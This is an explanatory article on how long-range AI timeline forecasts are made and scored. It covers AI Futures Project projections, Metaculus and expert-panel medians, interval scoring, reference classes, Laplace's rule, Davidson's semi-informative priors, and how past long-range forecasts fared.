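# Uncertainty in long-range AI forecasts and whether evidence can narrow it

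## What AI forecasts predict and how their ranges are stated

Long-range AI forecasts are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach a major milestone, such as doing every kind of work better and more cheaply than people, and of what will follow. Academic researchers, forecasting websites, non-profit groups and AI companies all make them, and their dates differ by decades. In November 2026 a small research group expected AI systems to take over AI research during the following year. The median expert on a large panel, asked that spring, put artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people at most mental work) at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Whether new evidence can narrow the range of dates is a separate question from whether it makes the forecasts more accurate, because a forecast can become narrower and less accurate at the same time.

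### Projections, forecasts, scenarios and ensembles

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes regular estimates of AI progress, has made four kinds of statement about roughly the same event, the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). This is the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

A projection describes what would follow if certain assumptions held, whether or not the forecaster expects them to hold. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) extended the recent rate of AI progress in a straight line and projected a SAR by the end of 2027. This assumes, among other things, that automation will not speed up research any more than it already has. A reader who rejects that assumption has no reason to accept the date, even if the arithmetic is correct.

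A forecast is a claim about what will happen, best stated as a probability or a distribution of probabilities. In the same post, Lifland and his co-authors all expect a SAR at some point in 2027, assuming that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. That assumption makes the forecast conditional. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of forecasting how a party's election win would change the chances of a stock market crash, rather than whether the party will win. If governments ordered a long pause in early 2027, the SAR forecast's condition would not be met, and it could not be scored as right or wrong.

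A scenario is one internally consistent account of how the future could go. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the group's best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, which narrates the coming of superhuman AI period by period and has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". They call it one of many possible futures. They then thought 2027 was the most likely year, while their medians (the dates they thought as likely to be too early as too late) fell somewhat later. A story with ten independent steps, each 90% likely, has only about a 35% chance of coming true in full. Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to work with, even where a particular one is improbable.

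A scenario ensemble is a set of scenarios or model runs built to span the plausible futures. The AI Futures Model, a computer simulation, produces one when its developers run it many times with different values for uncertain quantities. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that matched a new estimate that AI was speeding up progress at the AI company Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. The median date for a SAR in those runs was February 2027, earlier than the straight line gives, partly because automation speeds up further progress in the model. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later.

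AI Futures' February 2027 date is the median of a filtered ensemble, projected from the model and its inputs. The team's forecast is the broader claim about 2027, which also reflects several simpler extrapolations. The slowest of these points to mid-2028.

### Intervals, calibration and sharpness

An 80% interval conveys some of the uncertainty that a single date leaves out. It runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so the forecaster gives a 10% chance that the event happens before the first date and a 10% chance that it happens after the second date or never.

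Many sources report only the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which covers the middle half of the probability. For example, a 2025 copy of the page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus, gives a range of December 2025 to June 2032, with a median of November 2027. For a bell-shaped distribution, the 80% interval is about 1.9 times as wide as this range. The difference is larger for AI dates, which usually have a long tail on the late side. Two published ranges can therefore look different merely because one shows quartiles and the other shows an 80% interval.

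Sharpness is how narrow a forecast distribution is, whether or not it is right. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often such events occur: of many 80% intervals from a well-calibrated forecaster, about eight in ten contain the true answer. Suppose that three people give 80% intervals for some invention, which then arrives in 2034. Ana said 2027 to 2029, Ben said 2026 to 2126, and Chloe said 2028 to 2040. Statisticians can grade them with an interval score, where lower is better:

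score = width of the interval + 10 × (years by which the interval missed)

The multiplier for an 80% interval is 2 divided by the 0.2 of probability left outside it, which is 10. Ana scores 2 + 10 × 5 = 52, and Chloe scores 12. Ben scores 100, even though his interval contained the outcome, because it spans a century. An interval that wide would contain almost any outcome, so it is no use for planning.

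One invention is not enough to show who is calibrated. Ana may have been unlucky, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals miss one time in five. Asking all three forecasters fifty questions would give better evidence. A calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the answer about forty times. Twenty hits would show that Ana is overconfident, and fifty would show that Ben is too cautious.

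*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the main weaknesses of long-range AI forecasting. Readers can already check whether a published range of dates for AGI has narrowed, but to check whether it has improved, they mostly have to wait for AGI itself or for earlier milestones that stand in for it.

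### Where the forecasts come from

Expert surveys ask many researchers for dates or probabilities and report the median answer. AI Impacts, a research group, has run one such series since 2016. Its latest round was answered in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports 19,874 invitations for that round, a response rate of 10% and 1,580 people in the analysis. The sample comes from authors at six academic venues, where leading AI companies publish less and less, so it probably underrepresents the people closest to the newest systems.

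Forecasting platforms let anyone submit a prediction and combine the submissions into a single community forecast. According to The Decoder, Metaculus scores its participants over time, which gives them a reason to return and update their predictions. Prediction markets also combine many people's predictions, but their participants bet money.

Compute-based models project the computing power that goes into AI from trends in hardware and investment, then estimate when it will reach the amount a milestone requires. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes how the AI Futures Model does this for an Automated Coder (AC), the milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model uses "effective compute", which rises with better algorithms as well as more chips, and the hard part is estimating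 how much of it an AC needs.

Trend extrapolation continues a measured series into the future. For example, the AI Futures team takes the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, subtracts one, and estimates how quickly the remainder doubles. They then extend the curve until it reaches the level expected of an AC. In an invented example where the factor is 1.5 today and the remainder doubles every six months, the factor would be 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after eighteen months.

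The methods overlap because this last trend now helps set the compute requirement in the group's larger model, so agreement between two methods is weaker evidence than it looks. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five groups of experts and found none especially reliable.

Many of the models and extrapolations rely on two measurements. The first is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Requiring a higher success rate makes the horizon much shorter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success, while METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts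 it at 16 hours or more at 50%. Neither number means the model can replace a worker for that long. Ramez Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tests favour tasks a computer can mark as success or failure, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on messier real work.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It can therefore track progress over a long period, even though individual tests go out of use once the best models get nearly everything right. But index points have no natural unit, so a forecaster has to work out what a gain in points would lead to. Lifland and colleagues tried this by estimating how much each additional ECI point speeds up research. They forecast a SAR in December 2027 under one assumption about how far automation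 had already gone a year earlier, and in July 2027 under another.

### What data can and cannot reduce

Part of a range's width comes from chance variation. Someone who knows a die is fair still cannot predict the next roll, and a war that cuts off the supply of chips could delay AI in a way no one would foresee by studying AI. With more data, forecasters can measure this variation, but they cannot remove it from the next outcome. People disagree about how much of the future is chance, even for ordinary events. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film receipts. Daniel Reeves, one of the study's authors, takes this as a sign that forecasters may already be near the limit of what can be predicted. The blog's author gives a 70% chance that AI forecasters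 will go far beyond the best humans.

Missing knowledge is different because the fact exists but the forecaster doesn't have it. The current pace of AI research is partly an example. METR reported in November 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as before. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Data helps most with this kind of uncertainty, since outsiders could narrow their ranges about the present by reading what insiders have already read.

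Deep uncertainty is a state in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its inputs. For example, Lifland and colleagues' model had used the time horizon to set the requirement for an Automated Coder, but in August 2026 they said it was unclear which horizon would correspond to one, or whether any finite horizon would. People also disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and the two answers lead to vastly different dates. New data can help decide between competing models only if the models predict different values for that data. If two curves fit every point up to 2026 and diverge in 2028, a better measurement of 2025 won't show which is right.

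*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts and uncertainty within each expert's own answers each made up about half of the total variation. If "variation" means variance, the pooled distribution is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's own. One expert's range, even if honestly stated, therefore leaves out a good part of the total spread.

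### How the milestone moves the date

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same event, was 2116, 69 years later.

Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That could explain a delay, though perhaps not one of seven decades. It also fits poorly with the 2024 round as Portfolio reports it, where the question was when all occupations could be automated, a matter of capability. The medians there were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should not need another 56 years to become able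 to do every job. The researchers who ran the survey find the size of the gap unclear and suggest that definitions and wording account for part of it. Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of a single definition can shift the answers by ten to 15 years. Better questions might remove the part of the spread that comes from wording, which would remain even with better knowledge of AI.

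*Quickly, There's No Time*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), lists several meanings of "timelines", including the date when a system with certain abilities exists, the date of some effect in the physical world, and the date after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The AI Futures milestones are of the first kind and can occur inside one company. AI Futures also defines a milestone beyond the SAR, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

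Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* asks for the date of the first publicly known general AI system. It must be a single unified system, and either a direct demonstration or a credible statement by its developers counts as evidence. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, the system must also have robotic abilities, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date even if AI had completely changed office work.

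The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel that Murphy and colleagues describe, defines AGI by non-physical work alone. The system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asks for the date when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

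### Where forecasts stood in November 2026

The institute's dates are conditional, so they need to be converted before they are compared with the others. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each of these by 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This is only roughly right, because it treats the panel's median answers as if one person had given them. The unconditional median then falls between 2050 and 2065, and an unconditional 80% interval would start before 2039 and end after 2100.

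This panel and the AI Futures Project disagreed when they gave their forecasts, and differing definitions do not explain the gap. A TED-AI would easily pass the institute's test of skill, though it might fail on price or commercial availability, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts put the chance of having one before 2028 at 35 to 65%. The panel replied in April and May 2026, months before METR's report on Anthropic, so its views may have changed since. Forecasters still disagreed after that report. Thezvi, who had read it, put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

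The newest Metaculus values come from its list of AGI questions as of 26 July 2026. The dates in the table are for different milestones, which are listed with each forecast.

| Source | Milestone | Conditions | Forecast | Date made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely during 2027 | 10 November 2026 |
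| Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 | 10 November 2026 |
| Metaculus | First weakly general AI system | None | Median August 2028 | 26 July 2026 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | None | Median October 2032 | 26 July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 (80% chance) | Median 2050; middle half 2039–2065 | April–May 2026 |
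| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier tournaments) | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 (80% chance) | Median 2047 | April–May 2026 |

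## The argument that no narrow projection is credible

Some of the AI forecasts that people made in 2026 were precise to within a year or two, while others covered most of a century. There is a general argument against trusting the precise ones, which does not depend on finding a mistake in any of them:

1. A narrow range is credible only if it rests on a record with similar cases, or on a model that people have tested against outcomes.
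2. Advanced AI has no sufficiently similar cases.
3. Nobody has tested a model of its arrival against the outcome that the model predicts.

Therefore, no narrow long-range projection of its arrival is credible.

A narrow range here means an 80% interval only a few years wide. Under Premise 1, a forecaster can justify one with either a record of similar cases or a well-tested theory. A builder who has put up two hundred similar houses can predict to within about a month how long the next will take. No spacecraft had visited Pluto when NASA launched the New Horizons probe towards it in 2006, but engineers could still predict that the probe would arrive in July 2015, using laws of motion that astronomers had tested on planets and comets for centuries.

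Sarma and colleagues support both of the other premises. They write that AGI is unprecedented, which limits the value of historical analogies. They also point out that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models, find coding errors or test other assumptions, as researchers routinely do in other high-stakes fields. They draw a milder conclusion than the one above, advising decision-makers to treat predictions of specific years as tentative.

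The conclusion is that nobody has good enough grounds to rely on a narrow range of projected dates, though such a range may still turn out to contain the real date.

### What the conclusion leaves open

Someone who accepts the conclusion can still make narrow short-range forecasts. To predict the best benchmark score six months from now, a forecaster extends a measured series by a few points and soon learns whether the prediction was right. After many such predictions, the forecaster has a track record, which satisfies premise 1.

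A short horizon alone does not make a forecast credible, though. When Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, the date was only about a year away, but no company had ever reached that milestone. A good record of forecasting benchmark scores would therefore give their forecast only limited support. Its advantage over a forecast for 2050 is that people can check it sooner.

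A forecaster can think AGI is much more likely to arrive in the 2030s than in the 2130s and still have an 80% interval that covers most of a century. Rejecting narrow projections therefore doesn't mean treating all dates as equally likely, which would be impossible anyway because probability can't be spread evenly over an unlimited future.

### The reference class problem

Premise 2 depends on what counts as similar. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to supply a base rate, and every event belongs to many such sets. A city planning its first tram line could look at all tram lines, those in the same country, or those built by the same contractor. Narrower classes contain more similar cases but fewer of them, and no neutral rule determines how narrow the class should be. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It matters little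 when the classes give similar answers, but the candidate classes for AI give base rates for different things.

The best-known comparison is with earlier general-purpose technologies, which found uses across the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) put AI in the same category as electricity and the internet, partly as a prediction about the foreseeable future. They divide the rise of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with a new language model (invention), a legal research tool that uses it (innovation) and the tool's widespread adoption by law firms (diffusion).

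This class has good historical data. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. Even if AI followed the same path exactly, the range would be twenty years wide, and it would apply to economic effects, which could come long after the first AI able to do the work. In their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect gradual impacts even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. A forecaster could therefore accept the comparison with electricity and still expect AGI in 2028.

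Other people reject the comparison with electricity because of what they already believe about AI. Software spreads faster than factory wiring (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and Sarma and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. But Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the systems themselves, where better technical design cannot remove them. Whether electricity is a good guide depends on who is right, so the history of electricity cannot settle the dispute.

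The economist Robin Hanson has studied a longer history, in which the world economy moved from foraging to farming and then to industry, and grew much faster after each change. If advanced AI caused another such jump, the earlier ones would be its closest precedents in scale. But there have been only two, roughly ten thousand years apart. A single gap is too little evidence for a narrow date, especially as technology now changes far faster than it did among early farmers.

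AGI is also an ambitious research goal, so such goals form another reference class. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists 11 major scientific and technological advances with a median completion time of 75 years. Counting from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field, 75 years would end in 2031, but that date means little because the list contains only successes, and about half of them took longer than 75 years. Davidson tries to adjust for this by also using a more conservative estimate.

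Davidson's class with the best data is notable mathematical conjectures. According to figures he takes from AI Impacts, an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. But he considers this class the least informative, because he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like developing AGI.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to estimate a chance without choosing a reference class. He asked how confident people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and begins by treating every value of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n trials that all failed, the chance of success on the next one is:

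1 / (n + 2)

To apply this to AGI, count each year since 1956 as a failed trial. After 70 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/72, so the chance of another failure is 71/72. If that year fails too, the chance of failure in the following year rises to 72/73, and so on. The chance of ten more failures in a row is:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

Everything else cancels. The chance of AGI within those ten years is therefore 1 − 71/81, or about 12%.

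Under the same rule, the chance that AGI has still not arrived after m more years is 71/(71 + m). This falls to 90% after about 8 years, 50% after 71 and 10% after 639. Counting from 2026, the 80% interval runs from about 2034 to 2665.

Davidson thinks the rule's starting assumption overstates the chance of early success. Before any trials, the rule implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, although ambitious projects rarely succeed so quickly. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. It would be 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones.

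The start date of the count also matters. Davidson counted 64 failed years from 1956 and got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting from 1800 would have given 7%, and counting from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, would have given 43%.

### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson's solution is to keep the structure of Laplace's rule but replace the initial 50% with a lower chance, which he takes from common sense and reference classes. He calls the results "semi-informative priors", a prior being the probability someone holds before taking further evidence into account. If the initial chance is 1/N, the chance of success after n failures becomes:

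1 / (N + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. The formula assumes a rate at which failures lower the estimate, but Davidson finds that other reasonable rates make little difference when the initial chance is low.

The table shows the initial chances he drew from four reference classes. The last column gives the chance of AGI by 2036 under his formula, assuming 64 years of failure up to 2020.

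| Reference class | Initial chance per year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of serious research fields: optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12% |
| The same goals: conservative estimate | 1/300 | 4.2% |
| The same goals: lower bound | 1/3000 | 0.5% |
| Technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 8.9% |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% |
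| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% |

The answer varies by a factor of more than 20 even with the same formula and history. Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak. His central estimate was 1/300, and he favoured a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. For the ten years after 2026, an initial chance of 1/300 gives a probability of 2.6%, compared with 12% from Laplace's rule.

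The long wait since 1956 accounts for little of the lower figure. If the annual chance of AGI starts at 1/300, 70 years without AGI reduce it only to 1/370. Anyone who gets a much lower estimate from this method must have assumed at the outset that AGI would probably take many centuries.

A LessWrong commenter responding to *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, objects that a "first trial" of AGI is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability, so the method is useless. But the method does not require the trials to be real, because Davidson's formula amounts to a spread of probability over the total time or effort that AGI requires. An initial chance of 1/300 means that someone in 1956 should have given even odds of success within about 300 years. People can understand and debate that claim, though they still have to rely heavily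 on judgement.

### Counting effort and compute instead of years

A year in which a few dozen people work on AI hardly seems equivalent to one in which many thousands do. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial instead as a 1% increase in the total research effort that has ever gone into AI. He assumed that research in a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, and estimated from the number of published papers that AI research was growing by about 11% a year.

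At those rates, one year of AI research contains as many trials as 2.5 years in a typical field. The 64 years up to 2020 count as about 159 typical years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40. If the initial chance is still set at 1/300 per typical year, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. It rises because the extra trials between 2020 and 2036 raise the estimate by more than the extra failures before 2020 lower it.

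For computing power, or compute, each trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to develop a single AI system. To weigh compute against research, Davidson used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years. Total research effort had roughly doubled in that time. A factor of 44 is about five and a half doublings, so he treated one doubling of research effort as worth about five doublings of compute.

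He then assumed that compute would become 100 times cheaper by 2036 and that the most expensive training run would cost either $100 million or $100 billion. With the same initial chance, the lower spending figure gives 7% and the higher gives 13%. His overall central estimate for compute was 15%, because he also gave weight to comparisons with biological brains and to starting the count much later than 1956.

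| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more total research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These are all chances of AGI by 2036. To combine them, Davidson gave each way of counting an initial weight of 30%, left 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and then adjusted the weights because no one has built AGI so far. This gave an 8% chance by 2036, and other choices he found plausible gave between 1% and 18%. The same approach gave only a 20% chance by 2100, so his 80% interval would begin soon after 2036 and end long after 2100.

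He also considered whether AGI might require solutions to many separate problems. If the chance of success in the first 100 years stays the same, this assumption makes AGI by 2036 more likely. Early success becomes less likely when there are many problems, so more of the probability falls in later decades. With calendar years and an initial chance of 1/300, the estimate rises from 4.2% for a single problem to 6.9% for a hundred. The calculation includes no assumption about how many of the problems remain.

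Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI systems were to AGI and how quickly they were improving. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026 the omission probably made them too low, given METR's report of faster progress at Anthropic. Compute has also probably grown faster than he allowed for. In his scenario with a $100 million training run, the largest amount of compute rises by a factor of about 2,200 between 2020 and 2036. At fourfold growth a year, the low end of the rate Sarma and colleagues report since 2010, that increase would take less than six years.

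Premise 2 is therefore too strong. AGI has partial precedents, and judging by them, success in the first year of research is very unlikely and a wait of a century would be unsurprising. A more defensible version is that no reference class is both large enough and similar enough to AGI to support a narrow range.

### Whether steady trends can supply the missing model

Defenders of narrow forecasts can point out that some computing trends have held for decades. On Davidson's figures, the price of compute fell by a factor of 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, equivalent to halving every 21 months. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends as highly robust, but predictions of specific AGI dates as far from robust.

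Both ratings make sense, because a compute trend gives a date for AGI only when combined with an estimate of how much compute AGI needs. Davidson considered two possible guides to that amount: the roughly 10²⁴ operations a human brain performs by age 30, and the roughly 10⁴¹ that all animal nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Training the language model GPT-3 in 2020 already used about a third of the lower amount. If compute grew fivefold every year, getting from the lower amount to the higher would take about 24 years, a gap that more data on chip prices would not reduce.

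Some trends also last because companies work to maintain them. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, became a planning target for the chip industry. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to that pace. A shared target can keep a trend going while companies can afford to pursue it, but their past success does not show how long that will be.

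Forecasters can still make narrow forecasts of inputs such as chip prices, at least for a few years ahead, without contradicting the argument. These forecasts help people decide how many power stations or data centres to build. Over longer periods the ranges for inputs widen too. Davidson's two assumptions about the cost of the most expensive training run in 2036 differ by a factor of a thousand.

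### Whether the argument rules out too much

Every event is unprecedented in some respect. The 2024 American presidential election differed from every earlier one in its candidates and circumstances, but forecasters could still estimate the result. If uniqueness alone made a narrow range unreasonable, forecasters could never reasonably give one for any event.

The argument does not need such a strict standard. Elections have similar rules each time and regular polls, and forecasters can check how far off the polls were in previous years. If several sensible reference classes give roughly the same answer, it does not matter much that the next case is new in other ways. Davidson's reference classes, however, gave probabilities ranging from 0.5% to 12% for the same event.

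New Horizons had no close precedent either, but its engineers had a tested model. The equivalent for AI would be a reliable rule connecting compute, or the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, to the arrival of AGI. Forecasters can test parts of such a rule by predicting intermediate results, as they already do with benchmarks. A series of accurate predictions would weaken premise 3 before AGI arrived, though the step from those results to AGI would remain untested.

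### Whether wide ranges escape being tested

A forecaster who always gives a wide range is rarely wrong, which makes it difficult to tell whether the forecaster knows anything. The team behind *AI 2027* has made a similar complaint about Narayanan and Kapoor. The two write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the team often asks them what the world will look like in 2027, and they reply that it will look much like 2025. When the team asks about 2035 or 2045, they have no concrete scenarios to offer, which the team considers a deficiency. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such scenarios are only meaningful to people who already share the other side's view of AI. They also doubt that people will necessarily know whether someone has built AGI, even afterwards. If people can't tell, nobody could score a forecast of its date, however narrow.

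But a wide range with probabilities attached can still score badly. If AGI arrived in 2030, Davidson's forecast of 8% by 2036 would score worse than a forecast of 60%. People who decline to give a date for AGI can also make more specific predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test both predictions without agreeing on what AGI is.

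## How past long-range forecasts of AI turned out

A long record of accurate forecasts would be the best answer to the argument that no narrow projection is credible. No such record exists for AGI because it has not arrived, but researchers have checked long-range forecasts on other subjects, the inputs to some older AI forecasts, and a growing number of short-range forecasts about AI.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

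Open Philanthropy makes grants whose results may take decades to appear, so it wanted to know how far it could trust forecasts ten or more years ahead. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for old forecasts that would answer this question but could learn little from them.

Many forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that automation would progress to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether this would include a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else, or one that beat people at chess. If chess is enough, the forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, but it was wrong if the machine needed anything like general intelligence.

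Other forecasts gave a precise number but no range. A forecast from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, about 4% too high. Without a range, nobody can tell whether that error was larger than the forecaster expected. It would be a bad result for a demographer who was 90% sure of being within 1%, but a good one for a demographer who allowed for an error of 10%.

A forecaster can also build an impressive record by choosing easy questions. To detect this, researchers need to compare the forecasts with a simple alternative, such as extending the trend, and the old studies rarely allow that comparison. Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters had much reason to try hard, because as far as he could tell, the people who ran and funded even the most prominent studies never went back to check whether the forecasts were right.

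### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran one of the few studies that avoid most of these problems. In 1988 and 1997 he asked people for the probability that each of about twenty countries and groups would become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to 40 national borders. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

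The samples were small. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons. The 1997 group had 34 people, including 11 nuclear specialists and nine specialists in border disputes. They spent about a minute on each country.

The study used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The table compares the forecasters with a simple rule that gives every case the true average frequency of change. The rule is hard to beat because it uses a frequency nobody could have known in advance.

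| Subject | Years ahead | Simple rule | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear specialists could tell likely cases from unlikely ones even 25 years ahead. On average, they gave a 72% chance to changes that happened and 9% to changes that did not, while everyone else gave 52% and 13%. Border specialists did no better than the others, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast on border questions as on nuclear ones.

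Yes-or-no forecasts can be judged by their calibration, since they have no interval for the outcome to fall inside. Across all the periods and on both subjects, the forecasters' probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by about five percentage points. Their stated uncertainty was therefore about right, and they also did better than the simple rule.

This is evidence that people can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead, but the conditions were favourable. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly. Only three countries on the nuclear list changed status, and two of them, India and Pakistan, did so within weeks of each other in 1998. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a later discussion of the same data, calculates that 97% of the time, nuclear specialists looking 25 years ahead gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen change that happened than to one that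 did not. It attributes such high scores to a mixture of easy questions and unusually good forecasters.

AI does not change slowly, and its best-known milestones happen only once. Tetlock could learn something from the specialists because they had ranked about twenty candidates, whereas a forecaster who gives a single date for AGI provides only one answer to check.

### Predicted dates for human-level AI

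In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in 257 AI predictions going back to 1950. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates were much like non-experts'.

The dataset is too small and uneven to support the conclusion many people have drawn from it, that AI is always twenty years away. It consists of statements that people chose to publish, and someone who expects human-level AI in two hundred years has little reason to write an article about it. It also mixes different definitions of human-level AI, and few of the statements gave a range.

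The AI Impacts surveys avoid some of this selection by inviting everyone who has recently published at certain academic venues. They have included nearly the same question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) four times. Portfolio reports the median dates below.

| Survey | Researchers | Median date for HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | About 700 | 2059 | 37 |
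| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The median forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has moved 19 years closer. If researchers had always thought HLMI was 45 years away, the latest median would have been 2069. Most of the change came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

The 2023 survey also drew respondents from six venues, up from two the year before, according to AI Impacts. The different mix of researchers could explain part of the shift in forecasts, but probably not most of it, because the shift was large and the questions were nearly identical.

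Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for a second question in the same surveys, about the full automation of labour, moved by 48 years, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023. The median date for the first question moved by just over a decade in the same fourteen months. It is hard to see what researchers could have learned about AI in that time that would justify both revisions. More likely, many of them have no firm view about dates so far ahead, and small changes in what they imagine lead to large changes in their answers.

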